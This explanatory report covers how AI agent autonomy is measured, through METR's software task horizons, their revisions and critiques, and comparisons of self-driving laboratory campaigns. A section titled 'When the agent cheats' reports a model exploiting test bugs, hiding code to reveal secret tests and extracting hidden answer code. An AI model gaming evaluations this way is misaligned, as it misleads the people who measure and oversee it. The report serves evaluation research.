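Few research teams publish enough to show which decisions their agents made without a person. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, most of them purely computational, and found released code for 83% but execution traces or the random seeds needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Mansouri and colleagues released their software but not their prompts, and they share their data on request. Without the prompts, an outsider can't tell how strongly the principal investigator agent was pushed to reject weak evidence.

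The log should also show that the agent gave its reasons before it saw the results. A published cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it, can help show this. The diamond protocol required the agents to lock and hash their predictions before they analysed the test measurements. In the final run, they did this after collecting the data but before calculating any test averages. An outsider would therefore also want a record of which files the agents had opened by then, or predictions locked before the run began.

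After the second round of Google's aptamer campaign, the analyst agent concluded that high scores from a structure-prediction program were a poor guide to binding. The third round then tested this conclusion with 25 high-scoring designs, and none of them was a hit. About 20% of the whole third-round myoglobin library bound, so if the 25 had been typical, the chance of no hits would have been about 0.3%.

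Written reasons still may not be what caused an action. Cutts and colleagues warn that later steps often refined or replaced the rationales they quote. A more direct check is to return the agent to the same point, change the result it receives and see whether it acts differently. Because language models don't always respond the same way, the auditor would have to repeat this many times and calculate

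responsiveness = P(action | real result) − P(action | altered result)

If an agent calls a run inconclusive in 18 of 20 replays when a control fails, and in 2 of 20 when the control passes, its responsiveness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the second figure were 17 of 20, the responsiveness would be 0.05, and the control would have had little effect on the decision. Gupta and colleagues applied the same idea to settings in their test with shuffled outcomes.

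The auditor should also alter results that support an agent's theory. In the diamond study, that would mean keeping the failed controls but making the measurements contradict the theory. An agent that looks for drift only when results contradict its theory is being selective, even if each investigation is sound.

Repeating physical experiments for every replay would be expensive, so simulated laboratories could help. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), an agent requests experiments from a simulation built from a real laboratory's records. The simulation contains a fact hidden from the agent, such as the cause of an anomaly, and tracks what earlier requests used up. An auditor could run two copies of the simulation with different hidden causes and see where the agent's choices diverge.

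A high responsiveness score would show that the agent uses its results, but not that it exercises judgement, because a script that stops whenever a control fails would score exactly 1. To distinguish judgement from rule-following, the auditor would have to introduce a problem that none of the agent's rules covers, such as two swapped samples that still give plausible readings.

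## How is the task horizon of software agents measured, and how well has its trend held?

The task horizon summarizes a software agent's ability as a single number, the time a human would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% (or other chosen) chance of completing. The four laboratory proxies can't be combined into a single number because they have no common unit.

### From human times to a curve

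METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between two formats, given only some examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every attempt.

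The researchers then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers used estimates for the 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each agent then tried every task about eight times (METR's current procedure uses six runs). Each run counted as a pass or a fail. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

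p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the h and b that best match the agent's passes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%.

Suppose an agent has h = 2 hours and b = 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and p = 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. The 99% horizon would be 36 seconds.

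That slope is realistic for the early models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

### Two common misreadings

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions and often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. Plotting task horizons next to the unattended hours of laboratories would therefore compare two different quantities, even though both are measured in hours.

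The second misreading is to count a long list of short jobs as one long task. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split the work between them. It treats searching ten million words for one fact the same way. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This distinction is similar to the one between the number of experiments in a campaign and its sequential depth.

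An agent's measured horizon also depends on whose working time is used. METR's testers are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon might save an experienced employee only an hour or so on a typical task that takes a newcomer eight hours.

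### The trend and its revision

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, an increase of nearly 12 doublings. Across the leading models from this period, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate.

Agents had become better at recovering from mistakes. Repeating an action that hadn't worked caused 12 of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by the later o1. Agents did worse on "messy" tasks, such as ones without clear feedback, than on tidy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

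In January 2026 METR revised the set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and correcting 53, for a total of 228. The revision shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time from 165 days to 131 when counting from 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when counting from 2024. Much of the difference comes from the same models getting different scores on the new set.

| Model | Horizon with old tasks (minutes) | Horizon with new tasks (minutes) | 95% interval with new tasks |
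|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's on the old task set and about 61 times on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall. Still, the doubling time depends partly on which tasks are chosen.

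The three doubling times lead to very different projections. In one year, a horizon grows about 3.4-fold if it doubles every 207 days, 6.9-fold at 131 days and 17-fold at 89 days. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2028 at the slowest rate, in mid-2027 at the middle rate and in January 2027 at the fastest.

That starting point is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which surprised people who knew the data well. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March was calling that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The record in January was about five hours, held by Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and a doubling time of 131 days would have raised the record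 to about seven and a half hours over that period. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one result can't show that the trend had sped up again.

### Running out of long tasks

The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models still fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the rest are estimates. No task takes more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set, then a few weeks old, as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models pass most of it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

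The horizon estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve because there is so little data at the long end. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several reasonable ways in a March 2026 research note.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Pretending it never failed a task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
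| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is the strangest because better performance gives a shorter 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when an agent occasionally fails one, the fitted curve becomes flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon instead almost doubles, to over two hours.

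The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the estimated lengths within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably the most exaggerated, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR's correction for this is uncertain, and METR warns in the note against relying on the exact numbers. The note also describes a mistake in the original fitting that had raised the horizons of recent models. METR had fixed it earlier that month, which cut those horizons by up to 20%.

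All the figures in the table lie inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last only just does. The 12-hour figure is the least certain part of the result, so it needs to be quoted with the interval.

### When the agent cheats

METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

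METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

- about 11.3 hours if a cheating attempt counts as a failure, which is METR's normal rule (95% interval 5 to 40 hours)
- about 71 hours if METR throws those attempts out (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't settle which figure is right, because it is unclear how to judge a model's ability from runs in which it cheated. Scoring these runs as failures could make the horizon too short, since the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Scoring them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

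METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond others in software and research. That is sensible for judging one model, but the result can't serve as a fresh test of the trend because METR used the trend to interpret it. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

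### How robust is the doubling time?

The doubling time can be right even if every horizon is wrong, because an error that doubles all the human times also doubles all the horizons and leaves their growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

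This is reassuring about random error in the human times, but an error that grows with task length matters more because it distorts the scale used to calculate the doubling time. If the times for the longest tasks are too high, horizons have grown more slowly than the chart shows. Growth has been faster if METR's best testers took on the hardest tasks, because their speed would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this second possibility and has asked METR for the data. The January revision of the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, a larger effect than any of these variations had.

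Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. They find that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

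The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, so it includes the easy range from there to 30 minutes. Growth did not slow in the estimates beyond that range, although a slowdown might have been expected. They rose from two hours for o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every four months.

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks than before, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It also adds tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. METR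 staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Task horizons can therefore grow at a steady exponential rate on tasks that software can check, even if results elsewhere are much weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

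Naam takes those implied horizons from estimates that convert scores on a composite index of benchmarks into task lengths, not from METR measurements. Part of the gap could also come from the choice of people, since METR's contractors were up to 18 times slower than maintainers who knew the code. But Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the extrapolations, and a fixed difference in people's speed wouldn't explain that growth. If the gap keeps growing this way, the METR trend will become a poor guide to how much agents can do in real research, even if it stays accurate for METR's kind of task.

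### Does the failure rate change during a task?

The logistic curve summarises which tasks an agent completes. It contains no account of when, within a task, things go wrong. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its chance of success would then halve with each additional h of task length:

p = 2^(−t/h)

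This is the same assumption as the constant q in the arithmetic for laboratory robots. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, it gives quite different predictions from the logistic curve for every task length except two hours.

| | Logistic curve, b = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a two-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 23% | 6% |
| 80% horizon | 24 minutes | 39 minutes |
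| 99% horizon | 36 seconds | 1 minute 44 seconds |

Which curve is right barely changes the doubling time of the 50% horizon, but greatly changes forecasts of when agents will be highly reliable.

Zhao (2026) traces the later debate in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and found that the rate appeared to fall. In February 2026 Ord agreed and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. A falling rate would be encouraging for long tasks, because an agent that had got through the first few hours would be increasingly likely to finish.

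Zhao objects that the curve can't support this conclusion, however precisely METR measures it. Each point averages over different tasks, and the long tasks that agents complete are mostly ones that suit them. For example, half of the tasks at every length might be hard ones, on which the agent's chance of success halves with every 30 minutes of task length, while the other half are easier ones, on which it halves with every eight hours. The failure rate would be constant within every task. On one-hour tasks, the agent would succeed on 25% of the hard ones and 92% of the easy ones, for an average of 58%. On eight-hour tasks, it would almost never complete a hard one but would still complete half of the easy ones, for an average of 25%.

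Average success falls from 58% at one hour to 25% at eight hours, whereas a constant failure rate based on the one-hour average would bring it down to about 1%. The eight-hour average is higher than that because the hard tasks have dropped out of the successes, but someone who saw only the averages would take it as proof that the agent fails less as it goes on.

Real tasks do vary this much. METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao proves that an ordinary horizon curve with a slope like the one in the example fits equally well whether the failure rate within tasks is constant, falling or rising.

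Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding at a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one task four times as long. The horizon for four straight successes should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, for any mix of hard and easy tasks that is the same at every length. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found it to be only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. Runs of the same task therefore have more similar outcomes than a constant rate allows, and a falling rate would require their outcomes to be even less similar.

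In Zhao's own analysis of METR's individual runs, no model had a clearly falling failure rate. In the older data, the rate appeared to rise for all five leading models. In the newer data, it appeared to rise for nine of the ten leading models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none when the analysis included only tasks with measured human times. The method assumes that separate runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with length, and neither assumption can be confirmed from the data.

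Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Agents might fail more as a task goes on because early mistakes compound. Or the failure rate might stay constant during a task, and longer tasks might be harder for agents than the extra human time suggests. To tell these apart, researchers would have to run the same task many times at each of several lengths, for example the first quarter, the first half and the whole task.

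## Do the laboratory figures show a trend?

Whether the laboratory figures show growth depends mostly on the proxy used and the two campaigns compared. METR could fit a trend to software agents because it ran every model on the same tasks and counted the failures. Laboratory campaigns have no tasks in common. Each group picks its own goal, equipment and unit of counting, and usually publishes a single campaign.

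### The campaigns side by side

A few laboratories report unattended time directly. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) proposes "time without human input" as a standard metric and reports 8 hours 12 minutes for a system that mixed coloured liquids. The system mixed one colour at a time, at about four minutes each, so the run covered roughly 120 colours.

In the table, "up to" marks a maximum, such as the full length of a campaign in which people may have stepped in. "Not reported" means that the row's source gives no total. The last column uses the five kinds of decision, which range from settings to the research question.

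| Campaign | Planner | Unattended time | Experiments | Sequential depth | Instrument types | Highest kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool mobile robot, July 2020 | Bayesian optimiser | Up to 8 days | 688 | Up to 43 | At least 4 | Settings |
| Microdroplet reactor, 2023 | Reinforcement learning | 2 days | 700 samples | Not reported | 1 device with 5 modules | Settings |
| Colour matching, October 2023 | Optimiser | 8 hours 12 minutes | About 120 | Up to 120 | At least 2 | Settings |
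| A-Lab, late 2023 | Active learning | Up to 17 days | Dozens of materials | Not reported | 16 available (2024) | Settings |
| Coscientist, late 2023 | GPT-4 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 2 | Protocol |
| Illinois enzymes, 2025 | Protein models, then regression | Not reported | 446 and 448 variants | 4 | Not reported | Settings |
| CRESt, 2025 | Bayesian optimiser with language models | Not reported | 900+ chemistries | Not reported | Not reported | Settings |
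| GPT-5 and Ginkgo, February 2026 | GPT-5 | Not reported | 29,527 or 36,000 mixtures | 6 | At least 5 | Settings |
| Hong Kong solar cells, 2026 | Language model trained on recipes | Not reported | 50,764 cells | Not reported | Not reported | Settings |
| QuEra laser, 2026 | Claude | 16 hours | 363 | Not reported | Not reported | Response to faults |
| Flow chemistry, September 2026 | Agent with Bayesian optimiser | Overnight | 23 | About 18 | Not reported | Validity of results |
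| Google aptamers, October 2026 | Language-model agents | None, as people did the bench work | About 3,000 designs | 3 | None | Validity of results |
| AutoDNA, November 2026 | Language-model agents | Under 203.5 hours | 78 strands | Not reported | More than 20 available | Protocol |
| Diamond study, 2026 | Language-model agents | Not reported | Not reported | At least 4 | Not reported | Question |
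| Toronto, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | One 96-well plate | 1 | 4 | Protocol |

Seven of the 15 rows have no unattended time, seven have no sequential depth, and none has a firm figure for all four proxies.

Surveys of the field don't fill these gaps. Tobias and Wahab tabulate many self-driving laboratories, but they describe the chemistry, hardware and software mostly in words. Their entry for the Liverpool robot gives the number of experiments and days, while the one for Synbot, a synthesis robot from 2023, gives its floor dimensions. Volk and Abolhasani plotted throughput against unassisted lifetime, but left out every publication that didn't report both. Laboratories with long runs have more reason to report them, so a plot like this probably overstates how long laboratories in the field run unassisted.

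Tests of the planners are patchy too. Adesiji and colleagues found that only 40% of 111 studies of self-driving laboratories reported a direct effort to benchmark performance. In biomedicine, *From Task Executors to Research Partners* (2025) says that evaluations of closed-loop iteration are the exception. Abolhasani told NC State University that some autonomous systems seem to have problems with precision and robustness, which standard reporting would help to identify.

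### Growth rates from pairs of campaigns

The number of experiments shows the most impressive growth. It rose from 688 in July 2020 to more than 36,000 in February 2026, if one accepts OpenAI's total for the GPT-5 campaign. That is log2(36,000/688) = 5.7 doublings in 67 months, or one every 11.7 months. Using the lower total of 29,527 mixtures that Smith and colleagues give in their results changes the doubling time only slightly, to 12.4 months.

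Sequential depth fell over the same period, from an estimated 43 for the Liverpool robot to six for GPT-5, a halving every two years. The robot's optimiser worked in batches, and its 688 experiments make 43 batches if each held 16 vials. According to the University of Liverpool's *Experiment too big?*, the robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours, which allows four hours per batch. The true depth was lower if the robot started some batches before it had the results of the previous one, but a depth of six would have required about 115 vials per batch.

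Other pairs of campaigns give almost any answer.

| Proxy | From | To | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Liverpool, 688 | GPT-5, 29,527 | Doubles every 12 months |
| Experiments | Liverpool, 688 | Flow chemistry, 23 | Halves every 15 months |
| Experiments per day | Liverpool, 86 | GPT-5, about 160 | Doubles every 6 years |
| Sequential depth | Liverpool, 43 | GPT-5, 6 | Halves every 2 years |
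| Run length | Liverpool, 192 hours | AutoDNA, 203.5 hours | Doubles every 75 years |
| Run length | A-Lab, 408 hours | AutoDNA, 203.5 hours | Halves every 3 years |
| Run length | Colour matching, 8.2 hours | AutoDNA, 203.5 hours | Doubles every 8 months |
| Instrument types available | AI-Chemist, 14 workstations | AutoDNA, 20 | Doubles every 8 years |
| Instrument types available | Coscientist, 4 | AutoDNA, 20 | Doubles every 15 months |

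The eight-month doubling of run length is not evidence of a trend, even though it is close to the early estimate for software agents. It compares a stretch in which nobody intervened with a run in which people cleared waste and refilled reagents.

GPT-5's campaign ran 43 times as many experiments as the Liverpool robot's, mostly because it lasted about 23 times as long. Its daily rate was not quite double. Neither campaign's daily rate was remarkable, since *Infrastructure First* (2026) cites reports that Adam, the yeast robot of 2009, could start up to 1,000 experiments in a day, and that another platform could make up to 6,048 thin films a day. Those are peak rates, while GPT-5's 160 a day is an average over six months that includes idle periods. Even so, high throughput was clearly possible before language models.

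Two points can't establish a growth curve. An exponential and a straight line both fit the Liverpool and GPT-5 figures exactly, so we can't use them to choose between the two. Extended to February 2028, the exponential gives about 114,000 experiments and the straight line about 40,000.

Two points are also too few to measure how far campaigns scatter around the trend. Counts from 2026 alone run from 23 to 50,764, a spread of 11 doublings, which is twice the supposed growth since 2020. Even if a campaign typically lies only three doublings (a factor of eight) above or below the trend, the growth rate calculated from two campaigns 67 months apart would be 1.0 doublings a year. Its 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 2.5, so the data would be compatible with shrinkage. Narrowing the interval to half a doubling a year either way would take about 55 campaigns spread evenly over the same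 period, all counted by the same rule.

### Why a longer list would not be enough

Collecting 55 campaigns is feasible. The harder problem is that several things besides better autonomy could make the published figures rise.

One is the growth of the field itself. The largest campaign on record tends to get larger as more laboratories publish, even if no laboratory improves. The mathematics is the same as for the best result of a random search. Adesiji and colleagues show that after n random experiments the typical best result y satisfies

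F(y)^n = 1/2

where F(y) is the share of all possible results that are no better than y. Applied to campaign sizes, with the same scatter of three doublings and no change in the typical campaign, the record from 100 campaigns would be about seven times the record from ten. If the number of published campaigns grew tenfold between 2020 and 2026, that alone would account for 2.9 of the 5.4 doublings between Liverpool and GPT-5. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, but Adesiji and colleagues do describe a field that went from its first materials laboratory to being common in under a decade. A series of records also has the awkward property that it can never go down.

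Failed campaigns are missing as well. If a laboratory starts ten campaigns of 20 rounds each, nine break down by the fifth round, and it publishes only the tenth, the table records a depth of 20, although the laboratory's typical campaign lasted five rounds or fewer. One reason Ding and colleagues give to doubt an agent's claims is that the results may have been picked afterwards from many attempts, and they check whether research systems disclose how they selected what they report. Failures inside a successful campaign are easier to find than a campaign abandoned in its first week, which may leave no paper. For example, the agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) flagged failed experiments before it ranked a set of oxidants.

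Selection of this kind distorts a growth rate only if the selection changes over time. If published campaigns were always four times as large as typical ones, the doubling time would be unaffected, just as METR's is unaffected by an error that doubles all its human task times. In 2020, a robot that ran for a week was news. By 2026, a group might need thousands of experiments or a famous model to get the same attention, so its smaller campaigns would go unpublished and the published average would rise.

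Differences between sciences distort sequential depth more than the other measures. A round took four minutes in the colour-matching laboratory, about an hour in the flow-chemistry campaign, about four hours in Liverpool and about a month in the GPT-5 campaign. The number of rounds correlates much more closely with those times than with the year. Volk and Abolhasani found the same for throughput, which was limited by reaction speed in most of the papers they examined. Slow measurements also make it less clear what counts as a round. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that some measurements take seconds and others, such as stability in air, take years. A planner may therefore have to propose several rounds before it gets results from the first.

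Cheaper experiments could also raise the experiment count without any gain in autonomy. Volk and Abolhasani saw a slight tendency for laboratories with cheaper experiments to run more of them before reaching their best result. *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, credits the GPT-5 result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across a hundred parallel hypotheses, rather than to superior intelligence. It also reports that automation gives Ginkgo ten times as much data per dollar. If that is right, a fixed budget would buy 3.3 extra doublings of the experiment count with no change in the planner. The tenfold figure is a company's own estimate and should be discounted somewhat, but nobody thinks costs have stayed constant, as they would have to for the count to measure autonomy.

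The size and layout of the laboratory also affect the instrument count. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* that hardware choice depends on research aims, budget and the intended degree of automation. They distinguish compact systems, which combine several functions in one device, from systems in which robots carry samples between separate stations. The microdroplet reactor injects, reacts, cleans, measures and separates within a single platform, so it could count as one instrument or five. The A-Lab uses separate stations and counts as 16. A group that improved its laboratory by replacing its stations with one compact device would therefore have a much lower instrument count.

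Definitions vary too. Canty and colleagues note that "closed-loop" is supposed to mean no human intervention, but restocking and maintenance often aren't counted. An experiment can be a well, a mixture, a film or a finished solar cell. Unattended time also partly depends on how much autonomy people choose to allow. In a Toyota Research Institute survey with 102 responses, materials researchers described cases where they preferred partial automation to a fully self-driving laboratory. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* also reports that systems with a person in the loop tend to be preferable in practice. Canty and colleagues add that groups sometimes run their systems conservatively to reduce risk.

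For anyone interested in agents, the most serious problem is that the figures mix different kinds of planner. The Liverpool robot used a Bayesian optimiser and the GPT-5 campaign used a language model, so a line between them measures progress in laboratories generally, not in agents. Zhu and Cai argue that reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and error handling supply much of the autonomy in such systems. Even when an agent is in charge, it often doesn't decide alone. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced the decisions in three agent-run experiments at an X-ray facility and found that about half incorporated input from another participant, human or agent.

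Restricting the table to language-model planners would solve this problem but leave little data for fitting a trend. The earliest of these systems, Coscientist, has no total for experiments. Most of the others date from 2026, and the four with a known month ran 29,527 mixtures in February, 23 reactions in September, about 3,000 designs in October and 78 strands in November. These counts differ because the four groups were doing different things, so the drop after February doesn't show a decline in ability.

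### The case for a real rise

The last column of the table holds the best evidence of progress. In 2023, Coscientist wrote procedures for known reactions while people carried its plates. Three years later, the agents in the diamond study chose a research question, designed a test of their own answer and discarded a run that had supported that answer. Coscientist couldn't have done that even with more money or a bigger building. The main reservation is that Adam already formed hypotheses in 2009, although only about yeast genes. A general-purpose model can now do this for an apparatus that people describe to it in words.

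Agents have also moved into much larger laboratories. Coscientist had four types of instrument, and AutoDNA has more than 20. The two largest experiment counts in the table come from language models. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* describes sustained operation on physical instruments as largely unexplored, so today's runs may be short because few groups have tried long ones.

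The QuEra laser is the only entry in the table with a before-and-after comparison on one machine. The share of faults that needed a person fell from 42% to 0.7% after an agent rewrote the recovery script. A change in the science or the definition cannot explain the drop.

Much of this rise, though, comes from agents catching up with existing automation. The agent series started close to zero, so early growth was bound to look fast, and it may not continue at the same pace once agents have access to everything in a modern laboratory. People also still make some of the most important choices, such as which problem to study in the GPT-5 campaign. Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo told R&D World that humans are "still good at picking the scientific questions".

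The evidence indicates that agents have taken on a wider range of laboratory work since 2023, but it isn't enough to establish a growth rate. The change appears mainly in the kinds of decision agents make, the only proxy that isn't a numerical measure, so a doubling time can't be calculated for it.

### Testing a trend on later campaigns

We can settle whether a fitted trend is real by using it to predict campaigns not included in the fit. The test has four steps.

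1. Fix the proxy, the counting rule and the campaigns that qualify. For example, count distinct conditions in every campaign in which a language model chose most of the experiments.
2. Fit the trend to campaigns published before a cut-off date.
3. Publish predictions for later campaigns, with ranges, alongside those of a rival model such as no growth at all.
4. Score each prediction by its error in doublings, |log2(actual/predicted)|, so that a forecast twice too high counts the same as one twice too low.

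A rough test is already possible. The line through the Liverpool and GPT-5 figures predicts 43,700 experiments for September 2026 and 46,300 for October, while the no-growth model predicts 688 for both months.

| Later campaign | Actual | Error of the 12-month doubling | Error of no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow chemistry, September 2026 | 23 | 10.9 doublings | 4.9 doublings |
| Google aptamers, October 2026 | About 3,000 | 3.9 doublings | 2.1 doublings |

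Both models fit the figures poorly, and the growth model fits them worse. It is also much too high between its end points. It predicts about 20,000 experiments in mid-2025, when the Illinois laboratory tested fewer than 450 variants of each enzyme and CRESt explored about 900 chemistries.

One could fairly object that the trend concerns the largest campaigns, and those groups weren't trying to run large ones. The Hong Kong solar-cell campaign supports the trend. Its total of 50,764 is within a factor of two of the trend line, whichever month of 2026 is used, while the no-growth model misses it by 6.2 doublings. With that campaign included, the average errors are nearly equal, at about five doublings for the growth model and 4.4 for the no-growth model.

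Because the trend is in record campaigns, it should be tested against later records. The same line predicts that the largest campaign published by December 2027 will cover about 100,000 distinct conditions. Its proponents would have to name in advance a result that would count against it, such as a record still below 50,000. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) does something similar for coding agents. It lists what would count against each step of its argument, starting with a lengthening of the software doubling time, which it puts at about 129 days since 2023, and it calls its projections an extrapolation, not a forecast. The software data are far better than the laboratory data, but *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) still does not treat the software trend as a settled law, partly because people disagree about what counts as the same task for models of different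 generations.

Passing the record test would not establish the cause, because a rich laboratory could reach 100,000 conditions by running an ordinary optimiser for longer. The prediction should therefore also cover a quantity that money affects less, such as the number of rounds completed as a share of the number that the reaction time would allow. The reactions in the GPT-5 campaign were meant to incubate for 20 hours, so about 220 rounds could have fit into six months. The campaign completed six, or about 3%. If agents are taking over the work between rounds, that share should rise in later campaigns on similar reactions, whatever the size of the laboratory.

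## What would a task-horizon measurement for laboratories require?

To measure a task horizon for laboratory work, researchers would need a fixed set of tasks ranging from short to long, the time an expert takes on each, pass criteria set in advance, repeated runs and a log of interventions. Four recent test sets come close, but none includes expert times.

### Choosing the tasks

The tasks should be harmless, because many groups would have to run them and publish the results. Food dyes, salt water and calibration samples would be enough, since the aim is to measure planning, handling and troubleshooting. The set might contain four tasks at each of five lengths.

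| Expert working time | Example | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Mix dyes to match a target colour | The measured colour is within a set tolerance |
| 90 minutes | Find the inaccurate channel on a pipetting robot | The agent names the right channel and the direction of the error |
| 4 hours | Identify the dyes in unknown mixtures | Every dye is right and the amounts are within 10% |
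| 10 hours | Find out why a sensor drifts, and correct for it | Corrected readings match a hidden reference |
| 24 hours | Learn how an optical instrument's settings affect its images | Predictions hold for samples the agent has not seen |

The task times are guesses, and timing experts as they do the tasks would replace these with measured times. Long tasks should be long because later steps depend on earlier ones. Under the rule METR uses for software, filling identical plates for 24 hours would count as a short task done many times.

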